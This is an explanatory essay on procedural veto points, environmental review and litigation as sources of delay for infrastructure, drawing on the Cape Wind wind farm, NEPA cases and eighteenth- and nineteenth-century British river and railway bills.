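# Procedural Veto Points and Litigation as Brakes on New Infrastructure Technologies

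## What is a procedural veto point, and why does new infrastructure meet so many?

A procedural veto point is a stage in an official procedure at which someone can stop or delay a project. Examples include a vote in a legislature, an agency's licensing decision, a planning hearing and a lawsuit against a permit. Railways, power lines, nuclear reactors and telephone networks have usually had to pass several veto points before anyone could build them or switch them on. The people who control these stages have delayed some projects, changed others and stopped a few. Lawmakers are now debating whether to create similar powers over frontier AI models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the limit of current capability.

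A veto point is a stage at which someone can hold up a project, even if it meets every limit on what it may do. A power station that stays under its emissions limit, for example, can still be delayed at a veto point. Many permits combine a limit with a veto point, since the builder must both meet the limit and wait for an official to confirm it. Rinehart (2024), in *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress*, draws much the same distinction between regulating conduct and stopping projects, but he counts only "needless" delays to "beneficial" progress as the work of vetoes. Whether a delay is needless or a project beneficial should be shown with evidence rather than assumed in the definition, because people can use the same veto point to stop good projects and bad ones.

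### Who holds the power

Legislatures have held this power longest. In nineteenth-century Britain, a company needed its own act of Parliament to take land for a railway. In the United States, a new railway line now needs approval from a federal agency, the Surface Transportation Board. Local authorities control work on streets and buildings, sometimes in great detail. In San Francisco, Rinehart came across a notice inviting the public to comment on a permit for one small wireless antenna. Landowners, neighbours and business rivals often have a right to object. When a falafel restaurant in the same city tried to open a second branch, a nearby competitor used the review procedure to force a public hearing, and the branch never opened. Courts can annul an approval after an agency has granted it.

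Only some holders of veto points can refuse a project on their own authority. An agency can turn down an application, but a neighbour can only demand a hearing, and a litigant must persuade a judge. These weaker powers still matter because delay costs money. Francis Fukuyama observes in *Too Much Law and Too Little Infrastructure* (The American Interest, 2016) that many banks will not finance a Californian project while a lawsuit under the state's environmental review law is pending. Even a plaintiff who eventually loses can therefore have something close to a temporary veto.

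### Why infrastructure starts from "no"

Infrastructure needs things that its builders do not own. A railway or power line crosses many properties, and any one owner can refuse to sell, so the promoter asks the state for a power of compulsory purchase. Cables and pipes run along streets that a city controls. A mobile network needs radio spectrum, for which the US government has auctioned licences since 1994 (Rinehart, 2025, *Eight Pathways to Overcome Vetocracy and Unlock Abundance*). In each case, an authority can withhold something the project needs. A line between two fixed places must also pass through whatever lies between them, and every county or state on the way may have its own procedure, whereas a factory owner who dislikes one town's terms can try the next town. The benefits are spread across a region, while the noise, digging and lost land fall on a few people, who therefore have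 good reason to object.

As a result, the default for infrastructure is "no until permitted", so a project cannot go ahead if nobody decides. If an official is overworked, a signature is missing or a second round of hearings is held, the project stays where it was, which suits its opponents.

Most software, by contrast, can be published without anyone's approval. An objector must then find a law that it breaks and an authority willing to act. Delay helps the developer, since the product stays on sale while others deliberate. Exceptions include software inside aircraft and medical devices, which needs approval, as medicines do. AI companies face both systems, because they write software but train and run it in data centres that need land, electricity and permits.

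### Environmental review, judicial review and standing

American disputes over veto points are largely about the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in effect since 1970. The law requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. Issuing a permit or paying for construction counts as acting, so the law applies to many projects that private companies and local governments propose.

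The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) describes three levels of environmental review. An agency applies a categorical exclusion to types of action that normally do little harm, and writes no study. The vast majority of federal actions are handled this way. If the agency is unsure whether the effects will be significant, it writes an environmental assessment, which under the statute should take no more than a year and 75 pages. If it expects significant effects, it must write an environmental impact statement, with a general target of two years and 150 to 300 pages before citations and appendices. The statement must cover the project's reasonably foreseeable effects and a reasonable range of alternatives. The agency invites public comment on what the statement should cover, usually publishes a draft for further comment, and then issues a final statement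 and a decision.

NEPA itself does not prohibit any project. An agency that has properly studied a harm may still approve the project if it decides that other benefits outweigh the harm. Courts enforce the study requirement through judicial review, in which they examine whether a public body decided lawfully, not whether it decided well. In a NEPA case, judges consider whether the agency acted arbitrarily, for instance by ignoring a significant effect. If it did, they can annul the approval that relied on the study. To bring a case, a claimant needs standing, the legal entitlement to sue, which in US federal courts usually depends on the claimant's own injury. A rafter who regularly uses the river below a proposed dam may have standing, but a person far away who merely disapproves of dams does not.

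A railway in Utah shows how these parts work together. In 2020 a group of seven counties applied to the Surface Transportation Board to build 88 miles of track from the oil-producing Uinta Basin to the national network. The Board published a draft statement that October, held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and issued a final statement of over 3,600 pages in August 2021. It approved the line in December. A Colorado county and several environmental organisations sued. In 2023 a federal appeals court annulled the statement and the approval, ruling that the Board should have looked harder at the extra oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage.

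The Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) reversed that judgment. The justices held that courts owe agencies substantial deference over the scope and detail of a study, and that a project can keep its approval even if the statement is deficient. The majority opinion calls NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock." The decision came three years and five months after the Board's approval, and construction had not begun. The opinion attributes this delay to the appeals court's ruling, but that ruling came only in 2023 and cannot by itself explain the delay before then.

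### Veto points, veto players and lawsuits

Political scientists developed the theory of vetoes to explain legislation, and it was later applied to construction. In *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, Immergut (1990) asked why doctors had blocked health reforms in some European countries but not in others. Private practitioners in Switzerland, France and Sweden opposed much the same proposals, so their preferences could not explain the difference. Organisation could not explain it either, because only the Swedish doctors lost, although they were well organised. Immergut's fuller working paper, *Political Arenas* (1990), puts membership of the medical association at well over 90 per cent of the profession in both Sweden and Switzerland, while estimates for France range from under 40 to over 60 per cent.

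The procedures differed. Swiss opponents could take a law to a referendum. In the French Fourth Republic, governments depended on unstable coalitions, and a modest bloc of deputies from several parties could stop a bill. A Swedish government with a stable and disciplined majority faced no comparable obstacle. Immergut concluded that there are "veto points within political systems and not veto groups within societies". France before and after 1958 offers a further comparison. That year's constitution let the government legislate by decree, and within two years de Gaulle's ministers had reorganised the hospitals and imposed a new system of fee schedules, after years in which parliament had blocked both kinds of reform. Much else changed in France in 1958, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021), which traces health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary, adds that an opposition's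 ability to use a veto point depends heavily on how settled relations are among parties and between parties and voters.

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, shifted attention from where a change can be blocked to who can block it. He defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary for a change in the status quo. Suppose each player accepts any proposal *x* that is closer to its ideal outcome *p* than the status quo *q* is, so that |*x* − *p*| < |*q* − *p*|. A change can then pass only if it meets this condition for every player.

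Suppose two authorities must agree on how many trains a day a proposed railway will run, and the status quo is none. One would like 40 and prefers anything below 80 to no trains. The other would like 60 and prefers anything below 120, so they can agree on any number below 80. A third authority whose ideal is 10 would shrink that range to below 20, and one that wants no trains would make agreement impossible. But adding an authority whose ideal is 50 to the first two would change nothing, because it would accept everything they could already agree on. A count of veto players can therefore mislead, since the distance between their preferences matters as much. Cohesion within a collective player also matters, because the more alike a committee's members think, the fewer majorities a proposer can assemble for a change. In his later book, *Veto Players*, Tsebelis uses the term "policy stability"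 to mean that the status quo is hard to change.

Tsebelis's model fits a neighbour who sues less well than an agency that must approve a railway, because the law requires the agency's agreement but not the neighbour's. Tsebelis conceded in 1995 that his account left out who has standing in court. He pointed to France, where the Constitutional Court grew in importance once sixty members of parliament could refer a question to it.

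Robert Kagan, a political scientist at Berkeley, studied what the model leaves out. He coined the term "adversarial legalism" for making policy, carrying it out and settling disputes through formal legal contests that the parties and their lawyers dominate. In *Regulation in a Litigious State*, an interview in The Regulatory Review, he contrasts it with the "bureaucratic legalism" common in continental Europe, where judges and officials control the contest. He traces the American style mainly to mistrust of bureaucracy. Congress acted on that mistrust in the 1960s and 1970s. As Fukuyama recounts in The American Interest's *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (2013), Congress widened standing so that many more people could sue to enforce the new civil rights and environmental laws.

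Kagan's best-known infrastructure case is Oakland Harbor, which the port planned to dredge in the 1970s for a new class of container ship. Many federal and state agencies had to approve the plan, opponents challenged successive schemes to dispose of the toxic mud, and a final plan emerged only in 1994. Rotterdam deepened its harbour at about the same time and finished far sooner. Kagan wants as few lawsuits as possible, but thinks them essential when promoters start a project without seriously considering its social or environmental effects. The Regulatory Review's *Kagan the Explorer* (2013) credits the same legal system with reforming brutal prisons and exposing what asbestos and tobacco companies had hidden.

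Fukuyama calls the American condition "vetocracy", or rule by veto, because many players can stop the government from acting and few mechanisms can force a decision. He blames the combination of a constitution that divides power, parties that no longer overlap and well-funded interest groups. For infrastructure, he stresses that federal, state and city bodies review the same project under overlapping powers, often in sequence. He cites a federal jobs programme at Oakland's airport that Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky described in *Implementation*. The programme had few entrenched opponents, but several dozen agencies took an interest in it, and the approvals alone would have taken four and a half years in the best circumstances. If a project needs the consent of twenty bodies, and each is 95 per cent likely to give it independently of the others, the chance that all twenty consent is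 about 36 per cent.

Fewer veto points do not guarantee quick building, however. In his 2016 American Interest essay, Fukuyama admires Germany, where a single authority typically finishes its review in about six months and opponents have one month to sue. But he concedes that Berlin's new airport was badly delayed and that Britain, despite its powerful central executive, had argued for years over a runway at Heathrow.

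Veto points also tend to accumulate. Scott Alexander offers a conjecture about why in *Ezra Klein On Vetocracy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. When officials push through a harmful project, journalists can interview its victims and the public demands a new check, but hardly anyone notices what they have missed when a check stops a useful project. Politicians therefore have reason to add checks and little reason to remove them. Alexander doubts that anyone could remove the checks without bringing back some of the abuses that prompted them.

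### When the blocked project is a new rule

The same stages can also hold up regulation. Immergut's doctors were resisting government control of their fees and employment. To make a rule, a US federal agency must publish a proposal, take comments and show that it has considered them. Fukuyama writes in *Why American Governments Can't Get Things Done* that a major proposal can attract hundreds of thousands of comments, and people who think the agency answered theirs inadequately can sue. Kagan observes that both liberals and conservatives challenge rules this way.

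Alexander asks why American regulations keep growing if vetoes have paralysed the government. He answers that a vetocracy blocks the use of power but allows restraints on power, including restraints on companies. The lawsuits against new rules suggest that the division is less tidy, since companies can use veto points too. Who gains from a stalemate then depends on what is allowed while it lasts. A railway cannot be built without a permit, so delay helps its opponents. When a product needs no permit, a lawsuit that stalls a proposed rule helps the firms that the rule would have bound, because they can keep selling the product.

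## How does an objection or a lawsuit turn into delay, redesign or abandonment?

An objection usually adds a condition, another study or another year to a project, and the developer then has to decide whether the project is still worth building. Objections rarely stop a project outright. Cape Wind, a proposed wind farm off Massachusetts, went through almost every stage of this process between 2001 and 2018. Its developer hoped to build the first offshore wind farm in the United States, with 130 turbines on Horseshoe Shoal in Nantucket Sound, about five miles from Cape Cod.

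### From application to second review

The developer first applies for permission, and officials study the proposal. *Massachusetts Cape Wind*, a page by the federal Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), dates the project's application to the Army Corps of Engineers to November 2001. The Corps published a draft environmental impact statement three years later. In 2005 Congress gave the Interior Department authority over offshore wind, and the agency that later became BOEM began its own study. It published the final statement in January 2009, more than seven years after the application. Objectors were not responsible for all of that time, because the change in the law meant that part of the work was done twice.

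While officials study a project, objectors submit comments, give evidence at hearings and lobby other agencies that have a say. Officials can respond by refusing the permit, asking for more information or attaching conditions. The Coast Guard, for example, required Cape Wind to mark its turbines for passing ships, file monthly reports during construction and research whether the turbines would interfere with marine communications.

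Some conditions threaten a project's income. The Fish and Wildlife Service expected Cape Wind's turbines to kill 80 to 100 endangered roseate terns and ten threatened piping plovers over the project's life. In a draft, it recommended stopping the turbines in poor visibility during certain weeks of the year. Cape Wind and BOEM objected to the cost, and the Service dropped the recommendation. The Interior Department still required "additional binding measures" to limit the harm from construction and operation when it approved the project in April 2010 (Department of the Interior, *Secretary Salazar Announces Approval of Cape Wind Energy Project*).

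A refusal is not always final either. In 2007 a regional body, the Cape Cod Commission, rejected the cables that would bring Cape Wind's power ashore, according to a court opinion published by FindLaw. Cape Wind then took the matter to a higher authority, the state's Energy Facilities Siting Board, which in 2009 issued a single certificate in place of nine state and local permits.

Opponents can sue once an agency has granted a permit, and in 2010 several groups challenged Cape Wind's federal approval. Filing a suit does not usually suspend a permit in the United States, so a developer may start building at its own risk. Opponents who want to prevent that can ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that halts work until the judge decides the case. Under the test in the Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), they must show four things:

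1. They are likely to win the case.
2. They are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. The balance of hardships favours them.
4. The order would serve the public interest.

Felling an old forest is a clear example of irreparable harm, because no later payment can restore the forest. The developer's losses from delay count under the third requirement, and the public's need for the project counts under the fourth. A weak suit should fail the first requirement. But even if the judge refuses an injunction, the developer could still lose its permit at the end of the case, after it has spent the money.

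Agencies win about 80 per cent of federal environmental-review appeals, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation*. When an agency loses, the judge can annul the approval (vacate it), send it back to the agency for correction (remand it), or do both. The judge can also leave the approval in force while the agency corrects it.

In March 2014 a trial judge in Washington rejected most of the claims brought by Cape Wind's opponents but ordered a remand requiring the Fish and Wildlife Service to decide for itself whether stopping the turbines was reasonable. In July the Service said it had consulted its own economist and still rejected the measure. The opponents challenged this response too, lost in November and appealed.

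The appeal succeeded in part. In *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Hopper* (2016), the D.C. Circuit annulled the environmental impact statement because BOEM had relied on inadequate seabed surveys. BOEM's own geologist had warned in 2007 that the data could not be used to describe the hazards around even one proposed turbine. The court also annulled the Service's statement on birds because the Service had used a new analysis by its economist but ignored the opponents' evidence that stopping the turbines would cost very little.

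The court left Cape Wind's lease in force but barred construction until BOEM had added proper surveys to its study. Judges in that court decide whether to halt a project after a violation by weighing the violation, the possible remedies and the public interest, including the harm delay would cause. This test is separate from the one for a preliminary injunction. BOEM completed the second review and announced a new decision in September 2017, according to its *Record of Decision for the Cape Wind Energy Project* (2017). Opponents can challenge a new decision in court too, so a project can go through the sequence more than once.

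### What delay costs

Delay aside, a project that needs ten independent approvals, each 95 per cent likely, has only about a 60 per cent chance of getting them all. Replacing nine of those permits with a single certificate that is 95 per cent likely raises the chance of clearing that part of the process from 63 to 95 per cent. Real approvals are seldom independent, because a sound project tends to satisfy every agency and a flawed one tends to fail at several. The chance of getting all ten is therefore higher than 60 per cent.

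Delay reduces the value of a project because investors could have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime. At a discount rate of 8 per cent a year, an investor values 108 next year the same as 100 today. A project that will be worth *V* when it opens in *t* years is therefore worth *V*/1.08<sup>*t*</sup> today.

Suppose a developer has spent 800 on a project that is ready to open and will be worth 1,000 if it opens now, a gain of 200. A four-year delay reduces the project's value to 735, which turns the gain into a loss of 65. The developer would still open the project, since it cannot recover the 800 and 735 is better than nothing. But an investor who had foreseen the delay would not have started.

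If the developer has not yet spent the 800, it can postpone the cost as well as the income, and a gain of 200 in four years is worth 147 today. Delay before construction therefore costs much less than delay after it, provided that costs do not rise and no contract or permit expires. This gives banks a good reason to wait for lawsuits to end, as many do in California.

The same arithmetic shows why a developer would settle a lawsuit it is certain to win. If the project cannot open until the case ends, a two-year delay reduces the value of the finished project from 1,000 to 857. The developer would therefore pay up to 143 to settle, plus whatever it would save in legal fees. The settlement could take the form of cash, a buried cable, a nature reserve or a different route.

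This figure is an upper limit. If the suit has only a one-in-four chance of causing the two-year delay, its expected cost falls to about 36. If many people could bring the same suit, paying one of them does little to prevent the others from suing. An objector who wants the site left alone may refuse any sum.

### Effects on other projects

The threat of a lawsuit also affects projects that nobody has challenged in court. *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy* (2024), from IFP, a think tank that argues for faster permitting, describes "litigation proofing", in which agency officials study more than the law requires so that a judge will find no gap. A former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency speculated that as much as 90 per cent of the detail in environmental reviews is there to ward off lawsuits.

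Better evidence comes from a working paper, *Permitting, Litigation Risk, and Energy Infrastructure Investment* (Liu, 2025), which compares lawsuits over energy projects across the United States with applications for a federal permit that projects near wetlands and waterways often need. Each additional lawsuit in an agency's area lengthened later permit reviews by 21 days on average, or about a quarter. A history of rulings against permits added 206 days. Agencies also became more likely to attach conditions to permits.

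A history of litigation in an area also reduced the number of new renewable energy projects seeking a grid connection there by about 4 per cent, while clear rulings from higher courts increased it by about 9 per cent. Even when a higher court ruled against a permit, later reviews became about 14 days shorter on balance, because officials now knew what the law required. So a lawsuit that delays one project may speed up the next if it settles a disputed point. Liu argues that developers take too few of these disputes to higher courts, because one developer pays for a ruling that helps all of them.

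A developer can also avoid some lawsuits by changing the project. According to IFP, some developers avoid federal land because building there would trigger a federal environmental review. The Department of Energy also changed its plans for power lines, after a court ruling. Congress had authorised it to designate corridors in which a federal regulator could approve new lines if the states did not. The department proposed two very large corridors in 2007, but in 2011 a court ruled that it must first write an environmental impact statement for them, which IFP considers practically impossible for such large areas. The department dropped the plan and later proposed a handful of much smaller corridors.

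Fear of a new review can also prevent useful changes. Planners who adopt a design that their study did not cover may have to restart the study, even if the neighbours prefer the new design.

Nobody can count the projects that developers never proposed. IFP calls them an "invisible graveyard" and admits they are hard to measure. Liu's estimate of 4 per cent covers only part of the effect, and only for renewable energy. It does not separate good projects from those that would have done more harm than good.

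### How Cape Wind ran out of time

Cape Wind had permits from 2010 but needed about $2.6 billion to build its first phase, and lenders wanted to see buyers for the electricity. The utility National Grid agreed in May 2010 to buy half of the output, and another utility, NSTAR, agreed in March 2012 to buy a further 27.5 per cent. The contracts required Cape Wind to complete its financing by 31 December 2014, a deadline it had already extended by a year.

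Cape Wind's opponents had been in court since 2002, when the Army Corps allowed a single tower for measuring the wind. *Town of Barnstable v. Berwick* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2014) lists later suits over the undersea cables, the state's environmental approval, the combined certificate, the National Grid contract and the federal approval. Judge Richard Stearns dismissed the *Barnstable* case, which concerned the NSTAR contract, in May 2014 and warned that litigation can become "a vexatious abuse of the democratic process". Utility Dive reported that William Koch, the oil and gas heir who funded much of the opposition, had publicly acknowledged that the aim was to make the project too slow and expensive to pursue.

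Sources differ on the number of lawsuits over Cape Wind. Power Magazine's *Cape Wind Finally Blows Out* (2015) gives 26, all of which failed. In *Another Legal Victory for America's First Offshore Wind Project* (2014), Katherine Kennedy, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, which supported the project in court, gives Cape Wind's own figure of 32, all of which Cape Wind had won by December 2014. Banker & Tradesman refers to more than 30 "court and administrative challenges", so the higher counts may include disputes before agencies.

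The unbroken record ended in May 2015, when an appeals court revived the suit over the NSTAR contract without deciding whether the contract was lawful, as Justia's *Town of Barnstable v. O'Connor* (2015) reports. The defeat over the seabed surveys came a year later. Both rulings came too late to affect the financing deadline.

In late 2014 Cape Wind was close to completing its borrowing, according to bankers quoted in IJGlobal's *Cape Wind's last stand*. It had lined up bank loans for part of a $1.95 billion debt package but still had to issue a bond guaranteed by Denmark's export credit agency. On 17 November the Massachusetts Energy Facilities Siting Board approved a change to the equipment that would connect the wind farm to the grid. The town of Barnstable and its fire district appealed in December. According to the Board's *Final Decision* (2016), Cape Wind later blamed that appeal for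 its failure to raise the money.

Cape Wind could have extended the deadline by posting $1.82 million in collateral. Instead, it wrote to the utilities on 31 December and argued that the litigation was an unexpected event beyond its control and therefore excused it from the deadline. NSTAR replied that everyone had known about the lawsuits when they signed the contract. On 6 January 2015 both utilities announced they were ending their contracts, which left Cape Wind with no buyers.

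Other deadlines then began to pass. In April 2016 the Siting Board refused to extend its approvals for the cables. offshoreWIND.biz's *Cape Wind Project Hits Another Roadblock* (2016) reported that the board's presiding officer had written that Cape Wind would need an "almost open-ended" extension. When BOEM issued its new decision in September 2017, Cape Wind still held its lease, but it had lost its contracts and its permission to bring the power ashore. It announced in December that it would give up the lease, which ended on 10 May 2018.

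Cape Wind failed for reasons besides the lawsuits. Power Magazine blames the price of its electricity, which was to start at 18.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than twice what the utilities were paying for wind power from land, and rise by 3.5 per cent a year. The head of NSTAR's parent company said that he had been waiting for the first possible moment to leave. The high price gave the utilities a reason to end their contracts once the missed deadline allowed them to. The project might have kept its customers if its electricity had been cheaper or if it had started earlier.

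It is also hard to explain why a company about to borrow nearly $2 billion did not post $1.82 million to save its contracts. IJGlobal found the source of the project's equity less clear than that of its debt, and Power Magazine suggests that the developer may not have had the cash. Cape Wind had been short of money before, and in 2010 federal officials let it postpone about $30 million of seabed surveys so that it could raise financing first. Cape Wind said it completed the surveys in 2012, but BOEM did not add the results to its environmental study before the court annulled the study.

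## How did Parliament slow and shape Britain's waterways and railways?

Cape Wind needed permits from many agencies, but a British company that wanted to make a river navigable in the eighteenth century, or build a railway in the nineteenth, could get its main powers from a single act of Parliament, which let it buy land and charge tolls. The bill still had to pass several stages in each House, and opponents could challenge it along the way.

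### From deposited plans to royal assent

A company or locality promotes a private bill to gain powers for itself. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage (2021), in *Private Benefits, Public Vices*, describe how railway bills worked in the 1840s. Up to a year before applying, a company found subscribers for its shares and plotted a route. It gave public notice, and to get a hearing the following spring, it had to submit its plans and a list of subscribers by 30 November. It also lodged the plans with a county official, so landowners and rival companies could see where the line would run and petition against it.

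If the House of Commons gave the bill a second reading, a committee of MPs heard the evidence, with barristers arguing for each side. According to UK Parliament's *Full steam ahead*, the witnesses usually included the engineer, local businessmen who described the likely traffic, and a company official who had to show that the company could raise the money. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel made 233 appearances. Most bills that failed did so in committee, since the full House approved nearly everything the committees recommended. A successful bill then went to the House of Lords and finally to the monarch for assent.

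Legislation of every kind often failed. The catalogue *Failed Legislation 1660-1800* counts 7,025 failed attempts against 14,216 acts, so about one attempt in three failed. When a Parliament was dissolved, any unfinished bill lapsed.

### River bills and their neighbours, 1690–1741

Before canals and railways, moving heavy goods inland by river cost about a third as much as moving them by road. But many rivers were too shallow or obstructed for boats. The local bodies in charge of them could make landowners clear the channel but could not buy land or charge boats tolls. A river navigation act created a company that could do both. It also capped the tolls and let a jury set the price of land if the owner and the company could not agree.

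People who expected to lose from a river improvement petitioned the Commons. When Bath promoted a bill to make the Avon navigable in 1712, Henry Parsons, who owned six mills on the river, asked MPs either to reject it or to make the promoters pay for the damage. Landowners in Somerset feared that boats would bring in cheap corn from Wales. The city of Bristol said the bill might encroach on its existing powers over the lower river. Bath replied that the scheme would employ the poor, increase trade and spare the roads. Nearby quarry owners supported it because they wanted to ship stone.

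The Avon petitions come from Bogart and Oandasan (2013), in *The Politics of Development in the Aftermath of Britain's Glorious Revolution*, a draft study of every bill for a new river company between 1690 and 1741. They count 69 bills, of which 33 became acts, although their table of results by decade implies a success rate nearer a third. Opponents petitioned against 43 per cent of the bills. As the share of bills opposed fell from half in the 1710s to 18 per cent in the 1720s, the share that passed rose from 19 to 72 per cent. The numbers are small, however, and opponents may have targeted weaker schemes. Bogart and Oandasan also note that river bills failed about as often as other legislation of the period, so the failure rate alone does not show that Parliament was especially hard on rivers.

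Their model helps explain how Parliament could reject a worthwhile project. Suppose a promoter expects to earn *b* from a river, its users would gain *g* from cheaper transport, and its opponents would lose *l*. The project is worthwhile if *b* + *g* is greater than *l*. But the promoter lobbies only for *b*, and in the model the ratio of the opponents' effort to the promoter's is *l*/*b*. If *b* is 10, *g* is 50 and *l* is 20, the river would bring three times as much benefit as harm, yet its opponents would lobby twice as hard as its promoter. MPs may still give weight to the users' gain, and users sometimes petitioned themselves, as the quarry owners did.

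Party politics could also affect which places obtained river acts. Bogart and Oandasan identified the majority party's MPs in each of 14 parliaments and compared their constituencies with the places that obtained acts. They looked separately at a constituency's own MPs and at those within 25 miles, because opponents lived 23 miles away on average. One more majority-party MP in the surrounding area reduced a constituency's chance of gaining its first river act in a given parliament by about 12 per cent, from 0.87 per cent to roughly 0.77 per cent. One more in the constituency itself seemed to raise the chance by about half, though this estimate is less certain. Acts were also more likely when the Whigs, who drew support from merchants and large landowners, outnumbered the Tories, whose support came more from the country gentry.

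The evidence behind these figures is thin. The main model fits 18 variables to only about 31 acts, and the variables are not jointly significant on a standard statistical test. The effect of a Whig majority also stops being significant once the model allows for wars, harvests and interest rates.

Bogart (2018), in *Party Connections, Interest Groups and the Slow Diffusion of Infrastructure*, used data on individual towns and found that the party connections and influence of neighbouring areas mattered about as much as geography and a town's own economy. According to a summary of his research, the Economic History Society's *When political interests block new infrastructures* (2017), a town's bill was more likely to succeed if many towns upstream had roads, and less likely if many towns downstream had harbours. These features of the neighbouring towns were as important as changes in elevation,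 his measure of a project's feasibility. A downstream port had good reason to object because it could lose business if boats no longer had to stop there.

Opponents of river bills delayed them more often than they defeated them for good. Extending navigation on most rivers took nearly 50 years, partly because promoters had to reintroduce the same bill several times. But the majority in the Commons changed hands seven times in the three decades after 1690, and few constituencies stayed in the minority for long. Bogart and Oandasan estimate that if half of every constituency's MPs had always belonged to the majority, Parliament would have passed a similar number of river acts in similar places. Britain's navigable waterways grew from 850 miles in 1660 to 1,600 in 1750.

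### Failed railway bills and what they cost

Some of the best-known railways also failed at their first attempt. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway lost its first bill because its engineer, George Stephenson, answered questions about the engineering inadequately, which exposed a real weakness in the company's case. UK Parliament dates the defeat to 1824, though historians usually place it in 1825. The company obtained its act in 1826 and opened the line in 1830, so the defeat accounts for only a small part of the wait for the railway. The Great Western Railway's first bill failed in 1834 after 57 days in committee.

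Long hearings were expensive. In an 1845 debate, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record, the prime minister, Robert Peel, told MPs that promoters had spent more than £75,000 taking the Rugby and Stafford railway bill through committee, only for it to fail. He had advised the House to pass it, and he believed the promoters would try again. The two towns are a little under 50 miles apart, so the failed attempt cost at least £1,500 per mile. Another MP, Robert Wallace, said that one railway bill had cost £100,000. Both totals are claims made in debate, not audited accounts. Peel thought barristers' speeches might be the main cause of the expense, and Wallace wanted to exclude barristers from the committees.

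Landowners could raise costs by threatening to petition and asking for more than a jury would award. But as the network grew, the fiercest opponents were increasingly other railway companies, many with competing schemes. In 1862 a parliamentary committee heard that about a quarter of the committees on opposed bills were "a regular gladiatorial fight".

### From local members to disinterested ones

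Private bill committees once had around 120 members, including the MPs for the places concerned. Supporters of this arrangement argued in the 1830s that local MPs had useful knowledge and a duty to represent the people a project would affect. Critics thought the conflict of interest mattered more, because an MP could vote on a line his constituents wanted or one he owned shares in.

William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade and later prime minister, proposed a different kind of committee on 4 March 1844. According to Hansard, it would have five members, chosen because neither they nor their constituents had an interest in the bill. Each would sign a declaration to that effect and promise not to vote without hearing the evidence. Competing railways would go before the same committee.

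Gladstone gave the example of Ashton-under-Lyne, a town in two counties, where rival companies wanted to build lines to Staleybridge. Parliament assigned bills to committees by county, and no rule determined which county's list should include these two bills. Earlier committees that combined the members for several counties had been large and unwieldy and had given local interests too much weight. Gladstone's colleagues considered keeping a few local members, but were advised that choosing among the local members would cause more jealousy than excluding them all.

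He presented the change as an experiment on perhaps eight or ten bills. The House of Lords already used small committees of disinterested members, and another MP, William Ewart, said they had worked well there. Henry Labouchere, who supported the plan, wondered whether 50 MPs would give up their time for bills that did not concern their constituents. John Hodgson Hinde objected to letting five people decide which railways were competitors. Parliament went ahead and used the new committees for hundreds of bills over the next two years.

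To give MPs expert advice, government officials at the Board of Trade also examined railway schemes and published their conclusions before Parliament considered the schemes. Lord Howick, an opposition MP, complained in the 1845 debate that the officials had heard his side for half an hour without telling it what its opponents had said. He was not a neutral critic, because he was involved in one of the railways they had examined, but he identified a way advice could work like a veto. Investors in the proposed London and York line had agreed to pay an extra £20 for each of its 60,000 shares if the Board's report was favourable, so the report could move £1.2 million between buyers and sellers before any MP had voted. Howick wanted the committees to treat such reports as evidence and to hear both sides before deciding.

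### Trading votes on other people's railways

Excluding interested MPs from a committee did not stop them from seeking favours from its members. In 1847 a newspaper, The Sun, described how the member for Yorkshire might judge a Cornish railway while the member for Cornwall judged one in Yorkshire, so that each could help the other. Political scientists call such an exchange of votes logrolling.

Esteves and Geisler Mesevage looked for signs of it in the sessions of 1845 and 1846. They counted an MP as interested in a railway if he had subscribed for its shares or if the route crossed his constituency. They then compared these interests with the membership of the committees. In their notation, *O* is a table showing which MPs judged which companies, and *V* is a table showing which MPs had an interest in which companies. Multiplying the first by the transpose of the second gives

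*M* = *OV*′,

where the entry *M*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of companies that MP *i* judged and MP *j* had an interest in. Two MPs could trade if *M*<sub>ij</sub> and *M*<sub>ji</sub> were both above zero. The study also included rings of three, in which each MP judged a railway that mattered to the next.

If MPs traded votes, an MP's favoured railways should have done better when those of his possible partners did better. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage found that they did, after allowing for party, business connections and the number of railways in which each MP had an interest. The strength of this link, *ρ*, averaged 0.825 in 1845 and 0.55 in 1846, where zero would mean no link. To estimate the share of railways that passed because of trading, they also had to allow for the number of possible partners and for the way one favour could lead to another. They attributed about 36 approvals in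 1845 and 37 in 1846 to vote trading, or nearly a quarter of the railways approved in the two sessions.

The rules make this pattern hard to dismiss as coincidence, because MPs had bought their shares and companies had fixed their routes before anyone knew who would sit on which committee. MPs therefore could not have chosen their investments to create opportunities to trade votes. Hidden shareholdings would also tend to make the study understate the effect. But no committee reported how its members had voted, so Esteves and Geisler Mesevage had to infer each member's behaviour from the committee's decision. They also had little information about the quality of the railways. The study offers strong circumstantial evidence that MPs traded votes, but it cannot identify a particular bargain.

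Companies that could benefit from a trade had lower market values than the others. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage estimate that investors lost between a third of 1 per cent and 1 per cent of GDP in total. They describe this as a cost to society, though passengers may still benefit from a railway that is a poor investment.

### How 8,590 miles got through

The procedure that had delayed the early railways did little to restrain a later boom. Low interest rates and a simpler law on forming companies encouraged investors to buy railway shares in 1844 and 1845, and promoters registered more than 1,200 projects in 1845. Parliament authorised 8,590 miles of line between 1845 and 1847, according to UK Parliament's *Fire and steam*. It held so many hearings that workmen had to put up temporary wooden committee rooms outside the building.

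*Fire and steam* counts more than 700 railway bills for 1846. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage count 210 in the 1845 session and 508 in the 1846 session, so the higher figure may combine the two years. In 1845 a typical committee sat for eight working days, compared with 57 for the Great Western.

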